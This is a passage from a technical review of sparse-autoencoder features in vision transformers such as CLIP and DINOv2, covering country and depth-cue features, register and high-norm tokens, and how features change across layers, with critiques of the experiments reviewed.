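Some patch features in CLIP respond to images associated with a particular country, rather than just to a colour or a body part. Stevens and colleagues found one that is active on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach. It is inactive on Machu Picchu and the Argentine flag, so it does not respond to South America or flags in general. Another feature responds to the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols but not to the Belgian flag. A third responds to symbols of the United States, including a portrait of George Washington, but not to a portrait of Louis XIV.

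Stevens and colleagues then searched their DINOv2 dictionary for a Brazil feature. The closest match was active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps. They concluded that this feature does not reliably detect Brazil.

Their other main example is a CLIP feature for crashes, which is active on car accidents, crashed planes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal in general. The closest DINOv2 feature is active on only some of these pictures, and its top ImageNet images do not fit the idea of a crash. DINOv2 has features for particular visual aspects of accidents, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but Stevens and colleagues found no single feature that covered both photographs and cartoons.

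They attribute the difference to language supervision. The word "crash" can appear in captions for both a news photograph and a cartoon, and "Brazil" in captions for both a flag and a pavement, which pushes CLIP to represent the pictures similarly. DINOv2 learns only from images, so it has no captions to link such pictures.

The evidence that CLIP has country features is fairly strong because they appear in separately trained dictionaries. Stevens and colleagues show three, Fry found others in the class token, and Zaigrajew and colleagues found features for Ireland and Germany in the pooled embedding. The evidence that DINOv2 lacks such features is much weaker because it depends on failed searches for a few concepts in one dictionary.

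The search method may partly explain why Stevens and colleagues found no Brazil feature in DINOv2. If they looked for DINOv2 matches as they looked for other features, they ranked candidates by total strength on the chosen patches. A feature that is very strong on many kinds of picture could then rank above a weaker one that is specific to Brazil. They also chose the sparsity penalty and learning rate by inspecting the resulting features, and different settings might divide DINOv2's activations differently. Even if no setting produces a Brazil feature, DINOv2 could still represent the same information with a combination of features.

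Researchers could test this more directly, without a dictionary, by training a linear classifier on DINOv2's activations to separate Brazilian street scenes and flags from others. They could then try the classifier on new subjects, such as carnivals or pavements. If it worked, DINOv2 would have a shared direction for Brazil that the dictionary had missed. If it failed but the same test worked for CLIP, that would be good evidence of a real difference between the encoders.

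It would still not show that captions caused the difference, because the encoders also differ in their training images and in whether patches have their own loss. CLIP may have seen more Brazilian flags and cartoon accidents, and DINOv2's patch loss may favour features tied to the appearance of one place in the image. To isolate the effect of captions, researchers would need to train two encoders of the same design on the same images, with captions for only one.

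Stevens and colleagues also compared the encoders in only one direction, starting with features from CLIP and looking for them in DINOv2. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) trained a single dictionary on several encoders and found geometric features that were specific to DINOv2. A search for those features in CLIP might have made CLIP seem to be the encoder that lacked features.

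The crash feature responds to damaged metal in general, so its activity on photographs of accidents may have little to do with the idea of an accident. Testing it on pictures of a scrapyard and of a collision with no visible damage would help distinguish a response to damaged metal from a response to accidents. The cartoons are the best evidence that the feature responds to the idea of an accident, because they look least like photographs of metal.

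### Border features in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied DINOv2 with a larger and much sparser dictionary. They used the Base version with registers, which has 256 patch tokens, one class token and four register tokens for each image. The dictionary was trained on all 261, so about 98% of its training vectors were patches. It has 32,000 features for 768-dimensional vectors and uses BatchTopK to keep an average of 8 features active per token. After 50 passes through 1.4 million ImageNet images, its reconstructions explained more than 88% of the variance.

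The dictionary also restricts which directions a feature can have. This makes the learned features more consistent between training runs, whereas ordinary dictionaries trained twice on the same activations often learn different ones. Fel and colleagues grouped the activation vectors into 128,000 clusters and required every feature's direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with non-negative weights that sum to one. A direction might be 0.7 times one centre plus 0.3 times another, but it cannot point far from all real activations. Fel and several of these colleagues had introduced the method in *Archetypal SAE* (2025), whose DINOv2 examples include separate features for parts of animals' faces and features for the area under an object.

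Some features in the larger dictionary come in pairs with almost opposite directions. One pair responds to vertical and horizontal lines, and another to white and black shirts. A feature's strength cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two features to cover both ends of one scale. The dictionary also has features for the left, right and bottom of the image, features active only on registers, and features active everywhere except on an object.

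To find out which features matter for a task, Fel and colleagues trained linear models on DINOv2's activations to classify images, divide them into labelled regions (segmentation) and estimate depth. A linear model's score for an output is the dot product of its weight vector w with the activation x. Since x is approximately a sum of feature directions d multiplied by their strengths f, the score is approximately a sum of one contribution per feature:

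w · x ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + …

importance of feature i = (average of fᵢ over all tokens) × (w · dᵢ)

The 50 most important DINOv2 features for segmentation were all active along the outlines of objects. Some followed animals' ears, others the edges of towers or the spines of sea urchins. The directions of the top 100 features were also more similar to one another than those of randomly chosen features. Fel and colleagues suggest that part of DINOv2's activation space is dedicated to boundaries.

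Features for grass or cars are missing from the top 50, even though the task is to label regions as grass, cars and so on. This may be because the formula uses a feature's average strength, which favors features that apply to many kinds of object. Suppose a border feature has an average strength of 0.5 and a dot product of 0.2 with the weight vector, and a car feature has an average strength of 0.01 and a dot product of 2. Their importance is 0.10 and 0.02. The car feature has ten times the effect per unit of strength, but it is active on so few patches that its average contribution is smaller.

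Segmentation experiments by Stevens and colleagues support this reading. They trained a linear model to label patches from DINOv2 activations, then suppressed one feature on all patches. Suppressing a sand feature changed the label of a beach to "earth, ground" and "water". Suppressing a bed feature changed the labels to "pillow" for the pillows and "table" for the bedspread, and suppressing a car feature removed all the cars and a van. Labels elsewhere in the pictures hardly changed, although they judged this by eye from selected examples. DINOv2 therefore has features for materials and objects that strongly affect segmentation where they are active, even though border features contribute more on average.

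Classification uses a wider range of features than segmentation or depth estimation. Fel and colleagues think this is probably because the classifier, with outputs for 1,000 ImageNet classes, can use many more directions. The comparison therefore reflects the design of the tasks as well as how DINOv2 organises its features.

### Three kinds of depth cue

DINOv2 was trained without any information about distance, but a linear model can estimate depth from its activations. A single photograph contains several clues to depth. Parallel lines converge with distance, shadows show the shape and position of objects, and fine texture often looks smooth in areas that are far away or out of focus.

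To find out which of these clues the features depend on, Fel and colleagues took the 100 features most important for depth, altered the images in five ways and measured how the activations changed. Each feature then had a profile of its sensitivity to the five changes. They arranged the profiles on a two-dimensional map with UMAP, a method that places similar items near each other, and found three groups:

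| Change to the image | Purpose | Sensitive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the whole image | remove fine detail | texture |
| Apply a local median filter | suppress shadows | texture, shadow |
| Apply a high-pass filter | emphasise geometric patterns | perspective |
| Warp the image | distort perspective | perspective |
| Enhance soft edges | preserve contours | none in particular |

The perspective features responded to converging lines, and the shadow features to cast shadows and gradual changes in light. The texture features responded to places where a detailed area meets a smooth one. Fel and colleagues identified the groups from both the example images and the profiles. They note that the groups match cues known from research on human and animal vision.

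The perspective group has the clearest support, because warping an image changes its lines while leaving much of its texture and shading in place. The shadow and texture groups are harder to separate. Both are sensitive to a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its surroundings and so removes small shadows as well as fine texture. They differ mainly in that blurring the whole image also affects the texture features. A better test for shadow features would add or remove shadows in computer-generated scenes without changing anything else.

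The features may also not fall into three groups. Many were sensitive to a mixture of changes, and gaps on the map can be misleading because UMAP preserves which items are neighbours but not the overall distances. When Fel and colleagues instead plotted the directions of the 500 features most important for depth, they saw two groups. The two plots do not contradict each other, because they show different things, but the list of cues is better supported than the division of features into three families.

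Changing the images shows what a feature needs in order to activate, but only the linear model connects the feature with depth. A feature for fur, for example, would also weaken when an image is blurred. A more direct test of the connection would be to suppress the perspective features and check whether depth estimates get worse mainly in corridors and streets.

### Anatomical features from pictures of insects

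The dictionaries described so far were trained mostly on general collections of photographs. Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, trained one on DINOv2 activations from BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of insect specimen photographs. One of its features activates on wings and another on antennae, across different groups of insects.

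A dictionary trained on specialised images is more likely to learn features for parts, because it has to reconstruct finer differences between patches. In a general collection, a single "insect" feature may account for most of what distinguishes an insect patch from a patch of sky or furniture. In a collection of only insects, that feature would be active almost everywhere and would do little to distinguish one patch from another, so the dictionary can reduce its error more by using its features for wings, legs and antennae.

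Dictionaries can also learn anatomical features without specialised images. Those trained on ImageNet have features for dogs' noses and birds' markings, perhaps because ImageNet contains so many dog breeds and bird species. Applying an ImageNet dictionary of the same size to the insect photographs would show how much anatomical detail the specialised training adds.

Pahuja and colleagues use the features to describe the traits of each species. They first look for features that are relatively more common in a species than in its genus, the wider group of closely related species. For feature z and species s, they calculate:

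frequency of z in s = (number of images of s where z is active) / (sum of this number over all features)

They do the same for the genus, and keep the feature if both frequencies exceed a threshold and the species frequency is higher. Suppose all features together have 10,000 activations in a species and 100,000 in its genus. A feature active in 80 images of the species and 500 of the genus has frequencies of 0.8% and 0.5%, so a threshold of 0.3% would keep it. Starting from 1,000 images, a threshold of 0.3% produced 7,897 trait descriptions, while a threshold of 1% produced only 20.

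The software then draws a box around the patches where the chosen feature is active. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, describes the contents. For one species of spider, it wrote that the legs were thin, elongated, light brown and segmented. The dataset has about 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 images.

Three experts rated samples of 30 descriptions on a five-point scale. When the model received three images of a species, the average rating was 3.91 with the boxes and 3.15 without them. The boxes helped, but they also changed the task. The model described one part when it had a box, but tried to cover the head, thorax, abdomen and legs when it didn't, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Testing boxes drawn by another method would show how much of the improvement comes from the dictionary. Because the experts rated the text, their scores do not measure how reliably the wing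 feature is active on wings.

The dictionary behind these results is not very sparse. It averaged 690 active features per vector of 768 numbers, compared with 8 in the DINOv2 dictionary of Fel and colleagues. Pahuja and colleagues report that more active features improved the descriptions, but the evidence is thin. At a threshold of 0.3%, the average rating was 3.91 with 690 active features and 3.87 with 242, a very small difference for samples of 30. At a threshold of 1%, it was 3.84 with 1,081 active features and 3.58 with 690, but the second average came from only 20 descriptions. Having many active features is less of a problem here than it would be for a person reading the dictionary, because the software filters the features by species before anyone sees them.

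Biologists already know about wings and antennae, so a dictionary would be most useful to them if it found traits that nobody had recorded. Such traits are also the hardest to check, because no labels exist for them. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025), who want to use dictionaries for open-ended scientific discovery, therefore start by testing whether features learned without labels match concepts people have already labelled.

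## How class, patch and register tokens differ

A vision transformer passes its class, patch and register tokens through the same layers, and their vectors have the same number of dimensions, so one dictionary can describe all of them. Researchers can then compare which features are active on each type, and how many.

### Counting active features by token

In their work on steering CLIP, Joseph and colleagues counted the active features on each token of ViT-B/32. Patches had 300 to 700 on average, and those near the centre of the image had the most in every layer. The class token had few active features in early layers and many in later ones, with the increase around layers 6 and 7 (of 12, numbered from 0).

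The difference between central and outer patches appears within a single dictionary, so the sparsity penalty can't explain it. Joseph and colleagues suggest that central patches contain more information. Photographers usually put the subject in the middle, and a patch showing part of a dog probably needs more features than a patch of lawn. But position could also affect the feature count directly. Repeating the count on photographs whose subjects lie near the edge would separate the two explanations.

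The tables Joseph and colleagues published with *Prisma* show the class token's change in more detail. In the table below, the two L0 columns come from ReLU dictionaries trained on all tokens with the same penalty. The last column gives the share of the 49,152 features that are ever active in TopK dictionaries trained only on class tokens, with k = 64.

| Layer | L0, all tokens | L0, class token | Live features, class-only dictionary |
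|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,111 | 40 | 47% |
| 3 | 2,054 | 78 | 5% |
| 5 | 1,954 | 229 | 22% |
| 6 | 1,718 | 321 | 29% |
| 7 | 1,688 | 494 | 66% |
| 9 | 1,534 | 1,053 | 99% |
| 11 | 1,405 | 1,189 | 98% |

The class token's L0 rises gradually, by about thirtyfold, with no jump at layer 6 or 7. The share of live features does jump there, from 29% to 66%. Both trends make sense because the class token starts out identical for every image. Until it gathers information from the patches, it varies little, so a small set of features can describe it. This doesn't explain why 47% of features are live at layer 0.

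L0 alone can be misleading about this change, and the number of live features is a better guide to how much the class token varies between images. *Prisma* also includes ReLU dictionaries trained only on class tokens, with very light penalties, and their L0 falls from 935 at layer 0 to 386 at layer 11. Only about 2,100 features are alive in the layer-0 dictionary, so each class token activates over 40% of them. L0 is therefore high at layer 0 because much the same features activate for every image.

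The gradual rise may also be specific to CLIP. *Prisma* includes dictionaries for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. In DINO, the class token already has 959 active features at layer 1, compared with an average of 549 over all tokens. From layer 4 onwards, the class token's count stays within about 11% of the average.

### Do images need more features than text?

Joseph and colleagues compared their counts of active features with those for GPT-2, a small language model whose dictionaries average 20 to 50 active features per token. They concluded that vision and language models differ fundamentally in how sparse their representations are.

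The *Prisma* tables give reason to doubt this. In 11 of the 12 layers, the patch dictionaries have penalties below 10⁻⁶, which barely discourage features from being active, and their L0 is between about 760 and 1,010. They explain 99% of the variance, but that means little with so many active features, because each vector has only 768 numbers.

Other dictionaries for image encoders use far fewer features:

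| Dictionary | Vectors | Sparsity rule | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues, layer 9 | CLIP B/32 patches | ReLU, penalty 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 855 | 99% |
| Joseph and colleagues, layer 10 | CLIP B/32 patches | ReLU, penalty 10⁻⁴ | 89 | 72% |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | CLIP L/14 pooled embeddings | ReLU, penalty 0.03 | about 490 | 82% |
| Ro and colleagues | CLIP B/16 patches, last layer | BatchTopK, k = 30 | 30 | 90% |
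| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2-B, all tokens | BatchTopK, k = 8 | 8 | over 88% |

Penalties from different studies are not comparable, because their effect depends on the scale of the activations. Still, the last two dictionaries are at least as sparse as those for GPT-2 and reconstruct most of the variance. The gap that Joseph and colleagues found therefore comes at least partly from how they trained their dictionaries.

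The 90% explained variance for Ro and colleagues' dictionary may overstate how well it describes ordinary patches. High-norm tokens can contribute much of the total variance because their vectors are so long, and the dictionary explains 98% of the variance in those tokens. A fair comparison with language models would train the vision and language dictionaries by the same method, then compare their L0 at equal explained variance on ordinary tokens.

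Joseph and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap, including that researchers developed the methods for text. They also note that CLIP ViT-B/32 divides an image into about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 can process 1,024 at once. Dividing an L0 of 500 by this ratio of about 20 gives 25, similar to the figure for GPT-2. This assumes that an image and a long passage of text need the same total number of active features, which nobody has shown. Comparing ViT-B/32 with ViT-B/16, which divides the same image into 196 patches, could test the explanation. If it is right, each patch of ViT-B/16 should need about a quarter as many features.

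### Features found only on class or register tokens

L0 gives the number of active features but not which ones they are. To find features that favour certain tokens, Fel and colleagues used their DINOv2 dictionary, which covers all three token types. They calculated a footprint for each feature, which is its average strength at each of the 261 token positions over 1.4 million images:

ω(t) = average strength of the feature at token position t

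p(t) = ω(t) / (sum of ω over all 261 positions)

footprint entropy = −(sum of p(t) log p(t) over all positions)

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 for a feature active only on the class token, log 4 (about 1.39) for one spread evenly over the four registers, and log 261 (about 5.56) for one spread evenly over all tokens. A feature that responds to dogs' noses would score close to the maximum, even if it covers only two patches in each photograph, because noses appear in different places. Low entropy therefore means that a feature favours the same token positions across images.

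Most features had high entropy. The low-entropy ones included some tied to a particular area of the grid, one active only on the class token, and hundreds active only on registers. The class-only feature is active on every image. Fel and colleagues suggest that it identifies the class token, because it is closely related to the position vector that the model adds to that token at the start.

The class token can contain more than one piece of information even though only one feature is exclusive to it. Fel and colleagues counted exclusive features, so a dog feature active on both patches and the class token would not appear in the count. The dictionary may also have learned few class-only features because class tokens make up only one in 261 of its training vectors. However, registers make up only four in 261 and still have hundreds of exclusive features, so the training mix probably does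 not explain the whole difference.

The register-only features shown by Fel and colleagues respond to lighting, motion blur, patterns of light refracted through water or glass, lens effects and artistic style. Some appear to respond to wide-angle distortion or a shallow depth of field. These properties usually belong to the whole photograph, so it makes sense for the model to store them in a token with no place on the grid. But Fel and colleagues interpreted these features from their top-activating images, and published only a selection. Adding blur to sharp photographs would test whether a blur feature responds to blur or to something else that blurred photographs share, such as sport.

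Adding DINOv2's registers to a linear classifier's input barely changes its ImageNet accuracy, which suggests that they hold little information about the object that the other tokens lack. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, trained classifiers on the class token and the average of the patch tokens, then added the registers. Accuracy fell from 82.28% to 82.12% for the small model and from 85.07% to 84.92% for the base model, and rose from 86.62% to 86.74% for the large model. The small effect fits the examples from Fel and colleagues, since knowing that a photograph is blurred or dimly lit does little to identify the animal in it.

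### Patches that lose their local content

Many models without registers use some of their patch tokens for image-wide information. Darcet and colleagues compared patches with their four neighbours at the start of the network and found that the patches that later become high-norm tokens are very similar to their neighbours. A patch in the middle of a clear sky, for example, contains mostly information that the model could recover from the patches around it.

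To find out what high-norm tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple models to predict information from a single token. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the tests on more encoders, including OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. They defined high-norm tokens as the 2% of patch tokens with the longest vectors in each model. The table gives results for the giant and small versions of DINOv2 and for a base-size OpenCLIP, with the ordinary patches first in each cell:

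| Test, ordinary / high-norm | DINOv2-G | OpenCLIP-B | DINOv2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the token's position | 45.5% / 7.6% | 6.8% / 8.2% | 28.1% / 19.2% |
| Average position error, in patches | 0.67 / 7.41 | 3.87 / 6.38 | 1.07 / 1.27 |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 337 / 926 | 573 / 984 | 383 / 522 |
| Accuracy in classifying the whole image | 50.0% / 68.3% | 59.2% / 69.5% | 55.6% / 57.0% |

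In DINOv2-G, high-norm tokens are much worse than ordinary patches at the local tasks and much better at classifying the image. The class token classifies images better still, with 81.6% accuracy. OpenCLIP-B follows the same pattern, except that position predictions are inaccurate for both high-norm and ordinary tokens. In DINOv2-S, the two kinds perform almost equally at classification. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no true high-norm tokens in that model's final layer, where the longest 2% of vectors are not much longer than the rest.

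*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that part of the mechanism behind high-norm tokens is a small set of neurons that adds very large values to certain tokens. Activating those neurons at other places in the image moves the high norms there. The high norms therefore come from this added signal, which the model could in principle put on almost any patch.

### Separate dictionaries for registers and high-norm patches

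If registers take over the role of high-norm tokens, the two should contain similar features. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained a separate dictionary on each. They used layer 8 of DINOv2-small, taking registers from the version trained with them and high-norm tokens from the version without. They defined high-norm tokens as the 2.37% of patch tokens with the longest vectors, about six per image.

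A vision-language model, Gemma 3, then wrote captions for the nine patches on which each feature was strongest. The captions for register features mostly described high-level subjects, while those for high-norm features described backgrounds and textures. Varma and colleagues concluded that high-norm tokens act as a "texture sink", storing texture and structure away from the other patches.

The captions are weak evidence for this. Gemma 3 received the pixels of the patch, and high-norm tokens usually lie in plain backgrounds, so it would probably have described a background even if the token's vector contained the identity of a dog elsewhere in the picture. The conclusion also conflicts with the results for DINOv2-G and OpenCLIP-B, where high-norm tokens are poor for reconstructing their own patch but good for classifying the image. The method is even harder to interpret for registers, because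 they have no patch to caption. As a further check, Varma and colleagues projected the activations into CLIP's space and found a similar grouping of features, but this does not show what information a background token contains about the rest of the image.

Varma and colleagues' choice of model raises another doubt, because Baxevanakis and colleagues found no true high-norm tokens in DINOv2-S. But Baxevanakis and colleagues looked only at the final layer, and Varma and colleagues used layer 8. The layer can matter, since Ro and colleagues found high-norm tokens in the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-B, while Baxevanakis and colleagues found none in its final layer. Plotting the token norms at layer 8 of DINOv2-S would show whether the selected tokens have higher norms than the others.

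Varma and colleagues also switched off the five most active features on each kind of token and measured how much the model's representation of the image changed. Its cosine similarity to the original dropped by 48.17% when they switched off register features and by 0.31% when they switched off features on high-norm tokens. They take this as evidence that register features matter far more to the model.

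But switching off the five least active register features caused almost the same drop, 47.05%. The dictionary's sparsity may explain this. The paper's method section describes a sparsity penalty, but its summary of the training results gives TopK with six active features. If the "least active" features came from those six, the two sets of five shared at least four features. If they came from the whole dictionary, they were probably already inactive, so switching them off probably changed nothing.

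In either case, much of the drop could come from the dictionary's errors. Varma and colleagues passed the altered reconstruction to the rest of the model, and the reconstructions from the token-specific dictionaries had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the original vectors. They did not describe adding back what the reconstruction missed, as Stevens and colleagues did in their ablations. Passing on the full reconstruction, with every feature left on, would show how much of the 48% comes from switching features off.

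A simpler experiment in the same study gives better evidence about registers. Varma and colleagues replaced whole registers with their average value, one at a time. Replacing one of the four lowered the similarity by about 0.01, and replacing a second lowered it by about 0.50. The model can therefore do without the image-specific content of one register, but not two. After such large disruptions, the same five dictionary features were the most active for every image, which suggests that the model failed generally rather than losing particular concepts.

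In DINOv2's registers, Fel and colleagues found features for lighting and blur, while Varma and colleagues found features for high-level subjects. These findings could both be right, because Fel and colleagues highlighted features that are active only on registers, which would leave out a dog feature that is also active on patches. A dictionary trained only on registers would need its own dog feature if registers contain that information.

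### Measuring how far a feature depends on context

High-norm tokens can move when the image hardly changes. Ro and colleagues showed this with their shifted crops, which contain many identical patches but start one patch apart. They measured how far the class token's attention over the shared patches moved between crops. In CLIP ViT-B/16, its attention to high-norm tokens moved by an average of 5.4 patches, and its attention to ordinary patches moved by 2.5. In ViT-L/14, the figures were 4.4 and 1.3.

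They then developed the Contextual Dependency Score to find out which features move in this way. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Choose the five ImageNet validation images on which the feature is strongest.
2. Make the two shifted crops of each image. If the model's grid is p × p patches, the crops share (p − 1) × (p − 1) of them.
3. Run both crops through CLIP and the dictionary, and record the feature's strength on each shared patch. This gives two maps, which line up by image content.
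4. Divide each map by its total, so that its values sum to one. Calculate the earth mover's distance between the maps, divide it by the diagonal of the shared grid, and average the results for the five images.

The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to rearrange one map into the other, where work is the amount of strength moved times the distance it moves. If a third of the strength has to move three patches, for example, the distance is 1. The formula for the score is:

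score = average over the five images of [earth mover's distance / ((p − 1)√2)]

A feature that follows an object exactly scores 0, because it is active on the same shared patches in both crops. On the 14 × 14 grid of ViT-B/16, the diagonal of the shared grid is 13√2, or about 18.4 patches. A feature that jumps five patches sideways therefore scores 5/18.4, or 0.27.

Ro and colleagues trained dictionaries on patches from the last layer of three CLIP models, including a version of ViT-L/14 that takes images 336 pixels wide instead of 224. Most features had low scores, with separate peaks at higher values. They placed a cut-off between the main peak and the others for each model, and called features below it local. The rest are context-dependent. The table also gives the average activation of each group on ordinary patches and high-norm tokens:

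| Encoder | Cut-off | Context-dependent features | Their activation, ordinary / high-norm | Local features' activation, ordinary / high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 0.14 | 7,247 of 24,576 (29%) | 1.7 / 83.5 | 31.5 / 10.4 |
| L/14 | 0.20 | 4,881 of 32,768 (15%) | 2.7 / 171.6 | 52.4 / 25.4 |
| L/14, 336 pixels | 0.13 | 10,445 of 32,768 (32%) | 8.9 / 173.7 | 50.9 / 89.3 |

The shares are not directly comparable because the cut-offs differ. The pattern is much clearer in the activations, where context-dependent features are 19 to 64 times as active on high-norm tokens as on ordinary patches. This helps to explain their high scores, because a feature that is active mainly on high-norm tokens will move if those tokens move between crops.

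High-norm tokens also activate few features, averaging 13 to 16 in these dictionaries compared with about 30 over all tokens. Their reconstructions still have a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 to the originals, so their vectors must lie close to combinations of a few directions. This leaves less room for detailed information about the whole image than their size might suggest, although small differences between them could still affect the model.

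Ro and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that a feature represents image-wide information. In their examples, some context-dependent features have related top-activating images, but others activate diffusely on pictures with little in common. A noisy feature with no clear meaning could also score high by moving unpredictably between crops, so a high score alone does not show that a feature summarises the image.

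### What the score misses

A low score does not always mean that a feature depends on local content either. A position feature, which responds to where a patch lies on the grid, can also score low. Suppose a feature in ViT-B/16 is active only at row 6, column 6. The second crop starts one patch lower and one patch further right, so its row 6, column 6 contains what was at row 7, column 7 in the first crop. When the maps line up by content, the active spot has moved one patch diagonally:

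earth mover's distance = √2 ≈ 1.41

score = √2 / (13√2) = 1/13 ≈ 0.077

This score is below the cut-off of 0.14, so Ro and colleagues' method counts the feature as local, even though the feature doesn't depend on the patch's content. The same happens in the other two models. Their shared grids are 15 and 23 patches wide, which gives scores of 0.067 and 0.043, well below their cut-offs of 0.20 and 0.13.

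A feature for night scenes would also count as local if it were equally active on every patch. Its map would be the same in both crops, so it would score 0 despite describing the whole image. Comparing the score with footprint entropy makes the problem easier to see:

| Hypothetical feature | Footprint entropy | Contextual Dependency Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's nose, wherever it appears | high | near 0 |
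| One fixed position on the grid | 0 | 0.077 |
| Equal strength on every patch | highest for patches | 0 |
| Jumps between background patches | usually high | high |

The two measures together would identify the fixed-position feature. Neither can distinguish the nose feature from the night feature with certainty, but the share of patches active in a single image would tell them apart.

### Removing each group of features

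To find out what the two groups contribute, Ro and colleagues removed one group at a time from the patch vectors by reconstructing that group's part of each vector and subtracting it. They then trained linear models for ImageNet classification, segmentation and depth estimation on what remained. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, so higher is better, while lower is better for depth.

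| Encoder | Features removed | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | none | 74.8% | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| B/16 | context-dependent | 75.5% | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| B/16 | local | 64.9% | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| L/14 | none | 80.8% | 26.7 | 0.803 |
| L/14 | context-dependent | 81.3% | 26.4 | 0.799 |
| L/14 | local | 78.3% | 13.9 | 0.888 |
| L/14, 336 pixels | none | 80.7% | 24.9 | 0.806 |
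| L/14, 336 pixels | context-dependent | 82.1% | 24.0 | 0.789 |
| L/14, 336 pixels | local | 82.9% | 15.5 | 0.883 |

Ro and colleagues found that removing local features badly damages segmentation and worsens depth estimates in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 (a newer encoder trained on images and text) and DeiT3 (an encoder trained on labelled images). This supports their view that local features provide the detail needed to describe each part of a picture.

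Removing local features is a weaker test than the size of the drop in segmentation suggests. On ordinary patches in ViT-B/16, local features are about 19 times as active as context-dependent ones, so removing them takes out most of what the dictionary describes. Segmentation would probably suffer after any removal on that scale. A better test would compare this drop with the drop from removing a random set of features with the same total strength.

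Removing context-dependent features slightly improves classification in all three models. One likely reason is that the classifier receives the average of all patch vectors, which a few high-norm tokens can dominate. Removing the largest components of those tokens gives the other patches more influence. The context-dependent features may still contain useful information. In ViT-B/16, the classifier still reaches 64.9% when the local features are removed instead, although the remaining vector also includes whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

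For depth estimation, Ro and colleagues attached the unaltered class token to every patch, so the linear model could still get image-wide information from that token. The small improvement after removing context-dependent features therefore doesn't show that depth estimation doesn't need image-wide information. Some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance, because each figure is the best of five runs with different training settings.

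The 336-pixel model is the exception for classification, because removing its local features raises accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%. Ro and colleagues suggest that context-dependent features become more useful for classification as models grow or take larger images. Removing local features also generally does less harm in the larger models among the other encoders. But the two versions of ViT-L/14 are the same size, so size cannot explain why they differ.

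Removing local features may help a classifier partly because it reduces the background's weight in the average. In the 336-pixel model, many background patches have unusually long vectors, and local features are even more active on these high-norm tokens than on ordinary patches. Ro and colleagues think the high-norm tokens share local features for plain backgrounds. Researchers could test this explanation by removing only the local features that are active mainly on backgrounds and checking whether accuracy rises by the same amount.

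## How features change from early to late layers

Most of the dictionaries described so far come from a single layer, usually one near the end of the encoder. Researchers who train dictionaries at several depths generally report that features become more complex, with mostly colours and lines in the early layers, objects and their parts in the middle layers, and scenes or whole classes in the last layers. This progression describes the overall mix of features well, but it is less useful for predicting where a particular feature will appear, because simple features can persist to the end of the network and the evidence for individual layers is often limited.

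### Two sets of dictionaries for CLIP ViT-L

*VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries on layers 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 of CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers, counting from 0. Each dictionary has 32,768 features and was trained on ImageNet. Features in the early layers responded to colour, simple textures and position on the image grid, those in the middle layers to the shapes and patterns of objects, and those in the late layers to scenes and events.

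They illustrate this progression with example features but give no counts, so it's unclear what share of layer 2 features respond to colour, or whether layer 22 has colour features too. All six dictionaries use the same sparsity penalty, which can affect layers differently, so some of the contrast between layers could come from the dictionaries.

Lim and colleagues chose layer 18 for their experiments because its features matched objects best, so objects are still prominent three quarters of the way through the network. They tested some of these features with LLaVA-Next-8B, a model that answers questions about images using CLIP's patch tokens. The model wrongly described an elderly person with a walking frame as sitting. When they set the layer-18 features for wheelchairs and sitting to zero, the answer changed to "standing", though this took two rounds because related features were still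 active after the first. The test supports their interpretation of a few layer-18 features, but they report no similar test for the colour features at layer 2 or the scene features at layer 22.

An earlier release, *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), covers eight layers of an open-source CLIP ViT-L/14. Each dictionary has 65,536 features, with 32 active per token, and was trained on about 4.5 million web images. The developers compared layers with Sort Eval, an automated test from Anthropic in which a model matches examples to the features they activate. This is easy only if each feature's examples have something in common. Layer 20 was the most consistent on this test, and the developers suggest it as an alternative to layer 22, which earlier work had used more often.

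They also warn that they have "not demonstrated anything to a high degree of rigor", and they give no scores, so the size of layer 20's lead is unknown. Even a high score would not show that its features are complex, since a feature that responds only to plain red could easily pass a sorting test.

The developers add that features at layer 20 activate most frequently. This is hard to interpret because every layer has 32 active features per token, so the average frequency over the whole dictionary should always be about 32/65,536, or 0.05%. The average could differ between layers if they counted images instead of tokens, or left out dead features.

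### A count at 11 depths

Kim and colleagues provide counts of each type of feature, which these catalogues lack. They trained TopK dictionaries throughout CLIP ViT-B/16, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. They labelled 200 features by hand at each of 11 depths in each model, or 6,600 in total. Their categories include lines, shapes, colours, textures, objects, backgrounds and positions, as well as "semantic" features for broader themes. Two other categories cover features that mix unrelated subjects and features with no clear meaning.

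In all three models, low-level categories such as colour and line were most common in the early layers, while objects and semantic themes became more common with depth. One of the models was trained on class labels and another on images alone, so the progression doesn't depend on captions.

One early feature, at layer 0 of the label-trained model, responds to L-shaped corners. It activates when the corner lies inside one patch but not when the patch grid splits it. This makes sense because a token at layer 0 still contains little information from outside its own patch. A feature at layer 5 responds to the foreheads of various animals, even when they look quite different.

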